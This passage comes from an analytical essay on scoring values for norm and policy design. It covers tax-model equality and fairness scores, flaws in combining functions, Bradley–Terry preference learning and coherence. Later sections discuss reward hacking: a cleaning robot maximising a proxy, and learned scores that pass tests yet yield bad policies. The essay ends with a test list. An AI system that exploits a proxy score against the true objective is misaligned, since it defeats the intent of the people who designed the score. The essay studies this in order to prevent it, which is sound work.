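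For equality, tax gets most of the credit and payback almost none. Montes and Sierra conclude that wealth differences shrink as soon as the taxes are collected. However, taxing everyone at the same rate leaves the Gini index unchanged, and the rates here are nearly equal. A rough calculation, not in the paper, covers the first step and assumes that everyone in a group starts with the group's average wealth (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and that nobody evades the tax. Collecting the tax lowers the Gini index only from 0.320 to 0.315, and paying back the fund then lowers it to 0.208.

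Payback gets so little credit because the baseline already includes equal payback. With equal shares, the Gini index would have fallen to 0.220, so the norm gets credit only for the further drop to 0.208. The choice of baseline is partly arbitrary. Montes and Sierra require the baseline to leave the society unchanged, but without taxes or fines the fund is empty, so any way of dividing it meets this requirement. If the baseline sent the whole fund to the richest group, the same payback norm would get far more credit.

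### How compatible two values are

Two values are compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the alignment with each is at least d. The highest such d is the lower of the two alignments, so it is −0.28 for the equality norms, 0.60 for the fairness norms and 0.71 for the norms that maximise the combined score. Choosing norms to maximise d directly gives 0.74. Pursuing fairness also raises equality well above its starting level, but pursuing equality leaves the alignment with fairness negative.

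Taking the lower alignment assumes that equal scores on the two values mean equal success, but scores with the same bounds don't necessarily have equal units. An equality score of 0.74 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.13, while a fairness score of 0.74 means that 87% of evaders are in the poorest group. If the designer rescaled one score, the search could settle on different norms.

The degree of compatibility is also calculated from averages over many runs, which can hide differences between runs. Suppose that under some norms, half the runs end with equality at 1 and fairness at 0, and the other half with the reverse. Both alignments are 0.5, so the values are compatible to degree 0.5, although no run achieves both. Norms that always give 0.4 on both values have a lower degree, 0.4. A designer who wants both values in the same society should take the lower score in each run and then average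 these scores, which gives 0 for the first norms and 0.4 for the second. Montes and Sierra note that the two calculations differ in general, and they use the one that averages each value first.

### A combined score that falls when a value improves

If x is a state's equality score and y is its fairness score, the combined score is −xy when both are negative and xy otherwise. Without the change of sign, a state that scores negatively on both values would get a positive combined score.

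The rule fixes that case but still fails in another. Suppose equality stays at −0.1 while fairness rises from −0.1 to 0.9. The combined score falls from −0.01 to −0.09, so a large improvement in fairness counts as a loss. This example is not in the paper, but it follows from the formula. Whenever one value is negative and the other positive, raising the positive one makes the product more negative. The state with scores of −0.1 and 0.9 gets the same combined score as a state that scores −0.3 on both.

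The same fault appears in the published results. Compared with no regulation, the equality norms raise equality from 0.34 to 0.95 and fairness from −0.59 to −0.28, but the combined score falls from −0.22 to −0.26. The norms that the search selected have positive alignments with both values, so the product rises when either alignment rises. But the search begins with random norms, and among those with negative fairness it can favour the less equal ones.

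Osman and d'Inverno give three conditions that would have exposed the problem. They apply them to combining the importance of several concepts, but a designer can use them for scores too:

- The order of the inputs makes no difference.
- If all the inputs are equal, the result equals them.
- Raising an input never lowers the result.

The minimum and the plain average meet all three conditions, but the signed product meets only the first. It fails the second because multiplying two scores of 0.74 gives about 0.55. This helps explain why the combined score in the last row of the results is only 0.56.

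A simple repair is to add 1 to both scores before multiplying them, and then rescale:

F(x, y) = (1 + x)(1 + y)/2 − 1.

Neither factor can now be negative, so improving one value never lowers the result. In the example above, F rises from −0.595 to −0.145. The result still ranges from −1 to 1, but moving the zero of each scale to its worst possible score changes the trade-offs between the values.

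### Weighted sums and the compromises they miss

A weighted sum, such as 0.6 times equality plus 0.4 times fairness, also rises whenever either value improves. These weights treat a gain of 0.2 in equality as worth the same as a gain of 0.3 in fairness, which assumes that gains in the two values are comparable. Learning such weights from people's choices is a separate problem. For any weights, the expected weighted sum depends only on the two alignments, so a designer can compare sets of norms under new weights without rerunning the simulation.

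John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) also gives a theoretical argument for weighted sums. Harsanyi combined the welfare of different people, but the mathematics also applies to values. Suppose that the ranking of lotteries on each value follows expected score, and that the overall ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms too. Suppose also that two lotteries tie overall whenever they tie on every value. Then the overall score must be a weighted sum of the separate scores, plus a constant.

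The last assumption is open to doubt. One set of norms might always score 0.5 on both values, while another scores 1 on the first value and 0 on the second in half the runs, and the reverse in the other half. Both sets average 0.5 on each value, so they tie under any weighted sum. Someone who wants a society to be equal and fair at the same time will prefer the first set. Multiplying the two scores gives the same ranking, with an expected score of 0.25 for the first set and 0 for the second.

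Weighted sums can also miss compromises entirely. Suppose a designer has three sets of norms to choose from, with these alignments:

| Norms | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the weights add up to 1, Z always has a weighted sum of 0.4, while the higher of the sums for X and Y is at least 0.5. So no choice of weights selects Z, although neither X nor Y is better than Z on both values. Maximising the lower of the two alignments would select Z.

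The tax results come close to this. Among the four sets of norms that the searches found, the fairness norms have the highest weighted sum when the weight on equality is below about 0.31, and the equality norms do when it is above about 0.83. Between those weights, the norms chosen for the combined score have the highest sum almost everywhere. The norms with 0.74 on both values have the highest sum only for weights between about 0.824 and 0.829, a range so narrow that it could result from rounding in the published figures.

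### Priority orderings

A designer who can't compare units between values can rank the values instead. If equality ranks first, the program picks the norms with the highest equality and uses fairness only to break ties. Exact ties are rare when scores vary continuously, so the second value hardly ever matters. In the tax model, the program would choose the equality norms over the norms chosen for the combined score, which have 0.24 less equality but 1.16 more fairness. Because the program estimates alignments from random runs, it could also choose between two sets of norms based on a difference that is due only to chance.

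A minimum level for the first value avoids both problems if the level isn't too strict. For example, the program could maximise fairness among norms with an equality of at least 0.7. From the four sets, it would pick the one with 0.71 and 0.88. This method can also find compromises that weighted sums miss. In the example with X, Y and Z, requiring an equality of at least 0.3 and then maximising fairness selects Z. The designer still has to choose the level, which implicitly determines how much fairness to give up for equality.

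### Scores from a value taxonomy

Osman and d’Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, turn their hierarchy of concepts for a value, which they call a taxonomy, into a score. Each property p has an importance I(p) from −1 to 1, where negative numbers mean that people oppose it, and the program measures the degree sd(p) to which behaviour satisfies it. With n properties, the alignment is

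[I(p₁)·sd(p₁) + … + I(pₙ)·sd(pₙ)] / n.

The example is the mutual aid community from the first section, which now understands fairness as two properties: a balance between giving and receiving help, and an even division of work among volunteers. The first has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and the second has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The alignment is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)/2 = 0.475.

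This is a weighted sum, so it relies on the same assumption of comparable units and can miss the same compromises. Dividing by the number of properties causes another problem, because the community would score only 0.75 even if it satisfied both properties completely. Adding a third property with importance 0.1, also completely satisfied, would then lower the score to 0.53. Even a property with zero importance lowers the score if it is counted. Dividing by the total importance instead would fix this when no importance is negative, and would give the original example a score of 0.63.

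The example also shows that a formula can easily contradict the value it is meant to measure. In words, fairness means that people don't ask for more help than they offer. But the formula for the first property is satisfied when the ratio of requests to offers is greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with that ratio, so the people who ask for the most and offer the least get the best scores. The designer also has to pick a maximum ratio to put the result on a scale. A ratio of 2 gives a satisfaction of 0.5 if the maximum is 3, but only 0.1 if the maximum is 11, so this choice affects how much the property counts relative to the others.

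### Diamond's objection

The earlier example of a coin toss for water also shows that expected final-state scores can't distinguish a fair lottery from favouritism. If one of two people gets a tank of water and the other gets nothing, the Gini index is 0.5 and the equality score is 0, whoever gets the water. A rule that tosses a coin and a rule that always favours the first person therefore both have an alignment of 0. Any score that doesn't depend on who gets the water also rates the two rules equally. If each final state scores c, the coin toss has an expected score of ½c + ½c = c, the same as always favouring the first person.

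Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised this objection in a comment on Harsanyi's paper. He thought an individual could reasonably care only about final states, but that society also has an interest in how it reaches them. He concluded that the independence axiom is acceptable for an individual's choices but not for society's.

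If the state includes the history of the allocation, as suggested earlier, the two rules lead to different outcomes. The simulation would then have to record each person's chance, and someone would have to decide how much a fair chance is worth.

Harsanyi and other defenders of expected scores reply that the lottery has no value in itself. It may prevent corruption or resentment, but a score can include those effects directly. Once the tank has gone to the first person, the second is no better off for having had a chance. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a judgement that many people hold firmly. A designer who wants to model those people's idea of equity can't simply overrule that judgement.

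Another option is to score people's chances by applying the formula to the average amount each person can expect. The coin toss gives both people half a tank on average, so it scores 1, while the rule that favours the first person still scores 0. But this method ignores how unequal the outcome will be. If the good were 100 litres of water, tossing a coin for all of it would score the same as giving each person 50 litres. Also, once the coin has landed in favour of the first person, the expected amounts are unequal again, so another toss would score higher than accepting the result. To prevent this, the program has to record that the second person has already had a chance.

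One compromise is a weighted average of the two scores, such as 0.7 times the expected score of the outcome plus 0.3 times the score of the expected amounts. For 100 litres, the equal split scores 1, the coin toss 0.3 and favouritism 0. Most people would probably rank them in that order. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the combined score violates the independence axiom, as Diamond thought it should. In the tax model, the program could calculate each agent's average final wealth over the 500 runs, but it would have to start every run with the same distribution of wealth. Otherwise the random starting positions would even out across runs and make the agents' chances look more equal than they are.

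### Scoring rules by the actions they regulate

Serramia and colleagues score norms without looking at final states. For each value, they rate from −1 to 1 how praiseworthy it is to do an action and how praiseworthy it is not to do it. An obligation to do the action promotes the value by half the difference between the two ratings, and a prohibition by the same amount with the opposite sign. A permission counts as a fraction of an obligation, and the designer chooses the fraction. The score for a set of norms is the sum of these amounts over all its norms and values, with more weight on more important values. A program then selects the highest-scoring set that contains no incompatible or redundant norms.

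In one of their examples, agents find rubbish on their way, and civility has a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. An obligation to clear rubbish that blocks the way promotes civility by 0.4 and timeliness by −0.5, for a weighted total of 0.3. An obligation to clear all visible rubbish promotes civility by 0.5 and timeliness by −1, for a weighted total of 0. The program therefore ranks the first obligation higher, even though the second promotes civility more. The weights come from a ranking of the values, but the program adds the weighted scores rather than giving the higher-ranked value strict priority.

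This approach can easily handle Diamond's case. If people consider drawing lots praiseworthy and handing the tank to a friend blameworthy, an obligation to draw lots scores well even though the final states are no better. The approach also needs no simulation. But someone has to supply the ratings, and Montes and Sierra object that earlier work by Serramia and colleagues took each norm's support for each value as given. Serramia and colleagues later derived ratings from a 2017 survey of European attitudes, which measures what people approve of but not what a rule would bring about.

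Adding up separate scores also misses how norms depend on each other. In the tax model, a fine has no effect if the chance of detection is zero, but it would add the same amount to the total whether or not anyone enforces it. Moderate taxes, nearly equal payback and fines for evaders could each get a good rating, and only a simulation would show that together they can make evaders the richest people in the society.

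## Learning a score from people's comparisons and testing it

Every method so far needs either a designer who can write a formula or someone who can supply ratings. People who disagree on a formula for equity can often still say which of two states is more equitable. A designer can collect such comparisons, fit a score to some of them, and test it on the rest. The same procedure works for comparisons of whole paths.

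### Fitting a score

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fit their scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a score f, the model predicts that a person will judge s' better than s with probability

p = exp f(s') / [exp f(s) + exp f(s')] = 1 / [1 + exp(f(s) − f(s'))].

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A gap of 0.05, as between scores of 0.85 and 0.80, gives only 51%.

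A designer therefore can't use 1 − Gini in the model without rescaling it. Its scores never differ by more than 1, so the model would predict at most 73% agreement that perfect equality is more equitable than one person having everything. The designer can fix this by multiplying every gap by a number β and fitting β to the comparisons. If 90% of people prefer the state that scores 0.85 to the one that scores 0.80, then β = ln 9 / 0.05, or about 44. When people compare paths, the scale also depends on whether the designer adds or averages the scores over time. With β = 1, a gap of 0.05 in each of 50 hours adds up to 2.5, which predicts 92% agreement, while the average gap is 0.05, which predicts 51%.

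To fit a score, the designer starts with a function that has adjustable parameters, such as a neural network or a simple formula like β × (worst-off level − w × average gap). For each comparison, the program computes p and adds a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's actual answer. If the model gave s' a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the person prefers s' and 1.31 when the person prefers s. A judged tie counts as half of each answer. The program then adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the total penalty. The penalty formula in the 2025 train study has ln p where ln(1 − p) belongs. This is presumably a misprint, because people's answers would make no difference to the penalty as printed.

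### What the noise adds

The model assumes that people's answers are noisy, and that they pick the lower-scoring state less often as the gap between the two scores grows. The size of a gap can therefore be used to predict how many people will prefer one state to another, which a ranking alone doesn't allow. Suppose 73% of people prefer state t to state s, and 60% prefer u to t. The fitted gaps are 1.0 and 0.4, so the gap between s and u should be 1.4, and 80% should prefer u to s. If 95% do, no score fits all three results under the noise assumption, so that assumption is wrong.

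Even when the assumption fits, agreement is a doubtful measure of how large an improvement is. Nearly everyone would prefer A⁺ to A, because the only change is an extra litre for each person in the smallest village. If 99% do, their scores differ by 4.6. States B and D are harder to compare, because B is better for the worst-off person and D has the smaller average gap. If 60% prefer B, their scores differ by 0.4. The extra litre would then count as eleven times as large an improvement as going from D to B, only because it is easier to judge. Fechner's assumption that all just noticeable differences are equal has the same weakness.

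The ratios between score gaps also depend on the shape of the noise the designer assumes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap for 99% agreement is 4.6 times as large as the gap for 73% agreement. With normally distributed errors, it is 3.8 times as large.

If people's answers are perfectly consistent, there is no noise to measure, so the comparisons don't determine the gaps between scores. Suppose everyone ranks s below t and t below u, and the data contain one comparison of each pair. Gaps of 5 and 10 have the same penalty as gaps of 10 and 5. Doubling all the scores always lowers the penalty, so the fit never settles, and the gaps depend on when the program stops. If the designer fixes the total range at 2, the lowest penalty puts t halfway between s and u. If the data contain the comparison of s and t twice, t moves to 74% of the way from s to u. Neither position reflects how much better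 people think t is than s.

A formula with few parameters narrows this down because it supplies the spacing. If the score is the worst-off level minus w times the average gap, someone who prefers B to D must have a w below about 2.3, and further answers can tighten that limit. But the spacing then depends on the designer's choice of formula.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* deals with the problem by using graded comparisons. Each answer is a number y between 0 and 1, rather than just 0 or 1, that records how much better one path is than the other. The paper keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but treats its output p as an exact measure of the gap between the two paths' scores instead of a probability. The penalty for a pair is lowest when p equals y, which happens when the gap is ln[y/(1 − y)]. If a chain of comparisons connects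 all the paths, these gaps determine every score, up to a constant added to all of them.

Few people could give such numbers directly. The paper suggests asking them to rate each path, say from 1 to 5, and putting the ratings into the formula. A difference of one point then gives y = 0.73, and two points give 0.88. This assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, but the graded answers were meant to settle whether they are. The result also depends on the number of steps, because one point still gives 0.73 on a ten-point scale, where it covers a much smaller part of the range.

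### Coherence, and what it leaves out

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluate a learned score by its coherence. For each person, they calculate the share of comparisons in which the score agrees with the person's answer, then average these shares across people. If a score matches nine of one person's ten answers and one of another's two, its coherence is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. Pooling all twelve answers would give 0.83. When nobody reports ties, a score that ranks states at random has a coherence of about 0.5.

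Because coherence depends only on direction, it stays the same under any increasing rescaling. A coherence of 1 therefore can't justify using the gaps in a weighted sum, as the supplement to the 2025 paper demonstrates with three options:

| Option | Score on value 1 | Score on value 2, version 1 | Score on value 2, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e₃ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

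Both versions rank e₂ first, e₃ second and e₁ last on value 2, so both can have a coherence of 1. But only version 1 can reproduce the ranking of a person who puts e₁ above e₂ and e₂ above e₃ overall. With version 1, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give e₁, e₂ and e₃ overall scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With version 2, no weights work, because putting e₁ above e₂ requires w₁ > w₂, while putting e₂ above e₃ requires w₂ > 0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂, which simplifies to w₂ > w₁.

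Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that a program should fit the scores for each value and the weights at the same time. People's overall choices then help to set the gaps between scores, much as preferences between whole paths do in additive conjoint measurement. But those gaps are only as reliable as the assumption that people combine values by a weighted sum.

### Real travellers

Of the three learning studies, only the one on train journeys used data from real people. Its 388 Swiss travellers said which routes they would take, but nobody asked them which route was more comfortable or efficient. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built those judgements from rules like the one for comfort described earlier. A coherence of 1 therefore means that the network learned the rules, but it isn't evidence about what travellers mean by comfort.

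The study includes four ways of fitting one set of scores to everyone:

| Method | Overall choices matched | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the choices and ignore the values | 96% | about 0.5 or lower |
| Fit both, without forcing coherence up | 90% | 0.83 |
| Fit both, with coherence first | 81% | 1 |
| Fit the values, then only the weights | 75% | 1 |

The last two methods match every judgement about a single value, but one predicts six percentage points more of the choices. The difference must come from either the gaps or the comfort scores in the 28% of cases where the rule gave no judgement, neither of which coherence measures.

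Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take the 96% in the first row as a sign that travellers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. Another explanation is that the network partly memorised the data. By my count, networks of the size they describe have about 2,700 adjustable parameters, and there were only 3,492 choices. No two travellers compared the same pair of routes, so the network never had to fit conflicting choices about the same pair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't mention setting any choices aside for testing, which would have shown how much of the 96% was memorisation.

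### Simulated firefighters and drivers

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, programs supplied all the judgements. In one simulation, firefighters choose between actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). In the other, drivers cross part of the Shanghai road network, and the values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

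For each value, the learning program received 10,000 graded comparisons of firefighting paths or 7,000 of driving routes. The test used 1,000 random pairs and various weights on the values, and counted gaps of up to 0.04 as ties. The learned scores were correct for about 99% of the firefighting pairs and all of the driving pairs.

These results confirm that the method can recover gaps when the answers include them. Each graded answer was calculated from the true score without error, so it contained the exact gap. The Shanghai case was especially easy because the true score for each value was one of the three road features that the network received. The paper proves that comparisons between four well-chosen routes could be enough in such a case. People would give fewer and less exact answers. At ten seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take one person about 28 hours.

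The program also inferred each driver's weights from the routes the driver took. For a driver with weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, it found 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The learned weights still led to the same routes. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so many different weights explain the same driving. On random pairs of routes, including routes no sensible driver would take, the learned score agreed with the driver's true ranking 95% of the time. A designer shouldn't read such weights as a person's priorities, even if they predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

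### What pooling hides

Fitting one score to many people makes disagreement look like noise. Suppose 60% of people judge equity by the worst-off person and 40% by the average gap, and everyone is certain of their judgment. If state B is better for the worst-off person but state A has the smaller average gap, 60% prefer B. The model then scores B 0.4 higher than A, as it would if every person leaned slightly towards B.

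Pooling can also produce a judgement that nobody holds. Suppose a third of people rank three states x, y, z from highest to lowest, a third rank them y, z, x, and a third rank them z, x, y. Then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three states the same score, although nobody thinks any two are tied.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preserve such differences by sorting people into groups, each with its own weights. Their program assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best match that traveller's choices, refits the weights, and repeats. With three groups, about 262 travellers care mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost. The single set of weights for everyone had put almost no weight on time or cost, so it misrepresented the priorities of about a third of the travellers.

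The share of choices matched rose only from 81% to 84.5%, and some rise is expected when a model has more weights to adjust. Information that the program didn't use gives better evidence that the groups are real. Business travellers make up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips make up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the whole sample.

All three studies assume that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. This may be reasonable for a train's speed or price, but it is doubtful for equity, since the French survey described earlier found that people disagree about whether an equalising transfer reduces inequality. A designer would then need a separate equity score for each group, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave to future work.

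### A good test result and a bad policy

The other 2026 study, by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, also uses simulated people and looks at societies with several value systems. It created 15 firefighters with five sets of weights, and 28 drivers with 14 sets. Each person compared 200 pairs of paths for every value and 200 for overall preference. The study used half of these comparisons for fitting and half for testing. Most of the paths came from nearly optimal behaviour, and the rest from random actions.

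They then trained programs to maximise the learned scores and evaluated them with the true scores. In the table, hypervolume is the area, measured from zero, of all combinations of professionalism and proximity that at least one trained program reaches or exceeds.

| How the program learned the firefighters' scores | Overall preferences matched | Coherence (professionalism, proximity) | Hypervolume |
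|---|---|---|---|
| From the fixed comparisons | 0.92 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0 |
| By asking during training (an earlier method) | 0.92 | 0.86, 0.92 | 35.4 |
| From fixed comparisons, then by asking during training | 0.97 | 0.97, 0.95 | 39.0 |
| True scores, for comparison | – | – | 40.5 |

The first two methods did about equally well on most of the held-out comparisons, but the first produced policies that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call incompetent. Its fixed comparisons covered paths produced by the simulated firefighters and by random actions. A program maximising the learned score could reach other paths, for which the score was wrong. The other two methods repeatedly collected judgements about paths the program had just tried. In the driving simulation, this also raised the share of overall preferences matched from 77% with fixed comparisons to 91% with the third method.

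A score can do well in a test but badly in use. Suppose a score ranks 1,000 states correctly, except that it puts the worst state first. It reverses only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%, so it would pass almost any test on random pairs. But a program that chooses the highest-scoring state it can reach will choose the worst state whenever it can reach it.

### When improving one score worsens another

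Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to maximise one score in place of another. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π'),

where J is the total reward that a policy can expect, with or without discounting.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1 but the robot gets a reward only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though those are worth more together. If it gets a reward for the attic and the bedroom, it never prefers a less valuable set of rooms to a more valuable one. Small changes in the true values can matter too. A reward of 1 per room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If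 the kitchen is worth 3, the robot wrongly prefers the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to the kitchen alone.

The main theorem is much stricter when a program may choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's total is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. In any other case, some change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The same condition applies even when considering only policies that do well on the proxy.

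A learned score can therefore rank every pair of states correctly, with a coherence of 1, and still favour the policy with the lower true average, as with paths P and Q earlier.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, such as a few fixed delivery schedules, there is a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward that isn't constant ranks the policies in one direction or the other along that line, so any two such rewards rank them either the same way or in reverse.

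The same paper considers errors in the simulation as well as in the score. Even with a perfect equity score, a simulation that underestimates how much water a village uses could rank two delivery policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that such reversals are practically unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward on a finite list of policies don't guarantee a safe simulation.

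Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is conservative, because it counts a reversal anywhere, even one a program might never come across. Laidlaw and colleagues offer a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as people's current behaviour. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its repaired reward is not hackable in that sense. The firefighters' fixed comparisons seem to have led to a failure of this kind, since the learned score agreed with most judgements about ordinary paths but led to much worse paths.

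### A test list

A designer can look for five faults before letting a program maximise a learned score.

1. **Reversed pairs.** Count how often the score contradicts held-out judgements. It is best to hold out whole states and whole people, because a score can often work out a missing comparison of A and B from comparisons of each with D. With 200 held-out answers and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Asking some questions twice shows how much agreement is possible. If people repeat 85% of their own answers and make random errors equally often on all pairs, even a perfect score would match only about 92%.

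2. **Invented ties.** Look for pairs that people rank strictly but the score treats as equal, or nearly equal if the program uses a tolerance. These can do as much harm as reversals. If the true scores are 0, 0.5 and 1 and the learned ones are 0, 0 and 1, a program will prefer spending 40% of its time in the best state and 60% in the worst to always staying in the middle one, although its true average falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

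3. **Invented rankings.** Let people answer "neither is better, and they aren't equal", and store that separately from a tie. If the designer records it as 0.5, fitting will pull A and B together, and also A⁺ and B, although A⁺ is better than A. Then fit the score several times from different random starting points. Where the fits rank an unranked pair differently, the data don't determine its order.

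4. **Sensitivity to rescaling.** Square the scores for each value, refit the weights, and run the program again. Coherence can't change. If the program's decisions do, they depend on gaps that the comparisons may not have settled, and the designer should ask people directly about the sizes of improvements.

5. **States that appear only after optimisation.** Train a program on the score, collect the states it reaches, and ask people to compare them with each other and with ordinary states. If agreement is lower than in the first test, add the new answers, refit and repeat. The designer should also write some comparisons by hand. In the drought, one should set the 5,000-litre delivery to the dry village against the leak that 1 − Gini prefers. A random sample of states would probably never include that pair.
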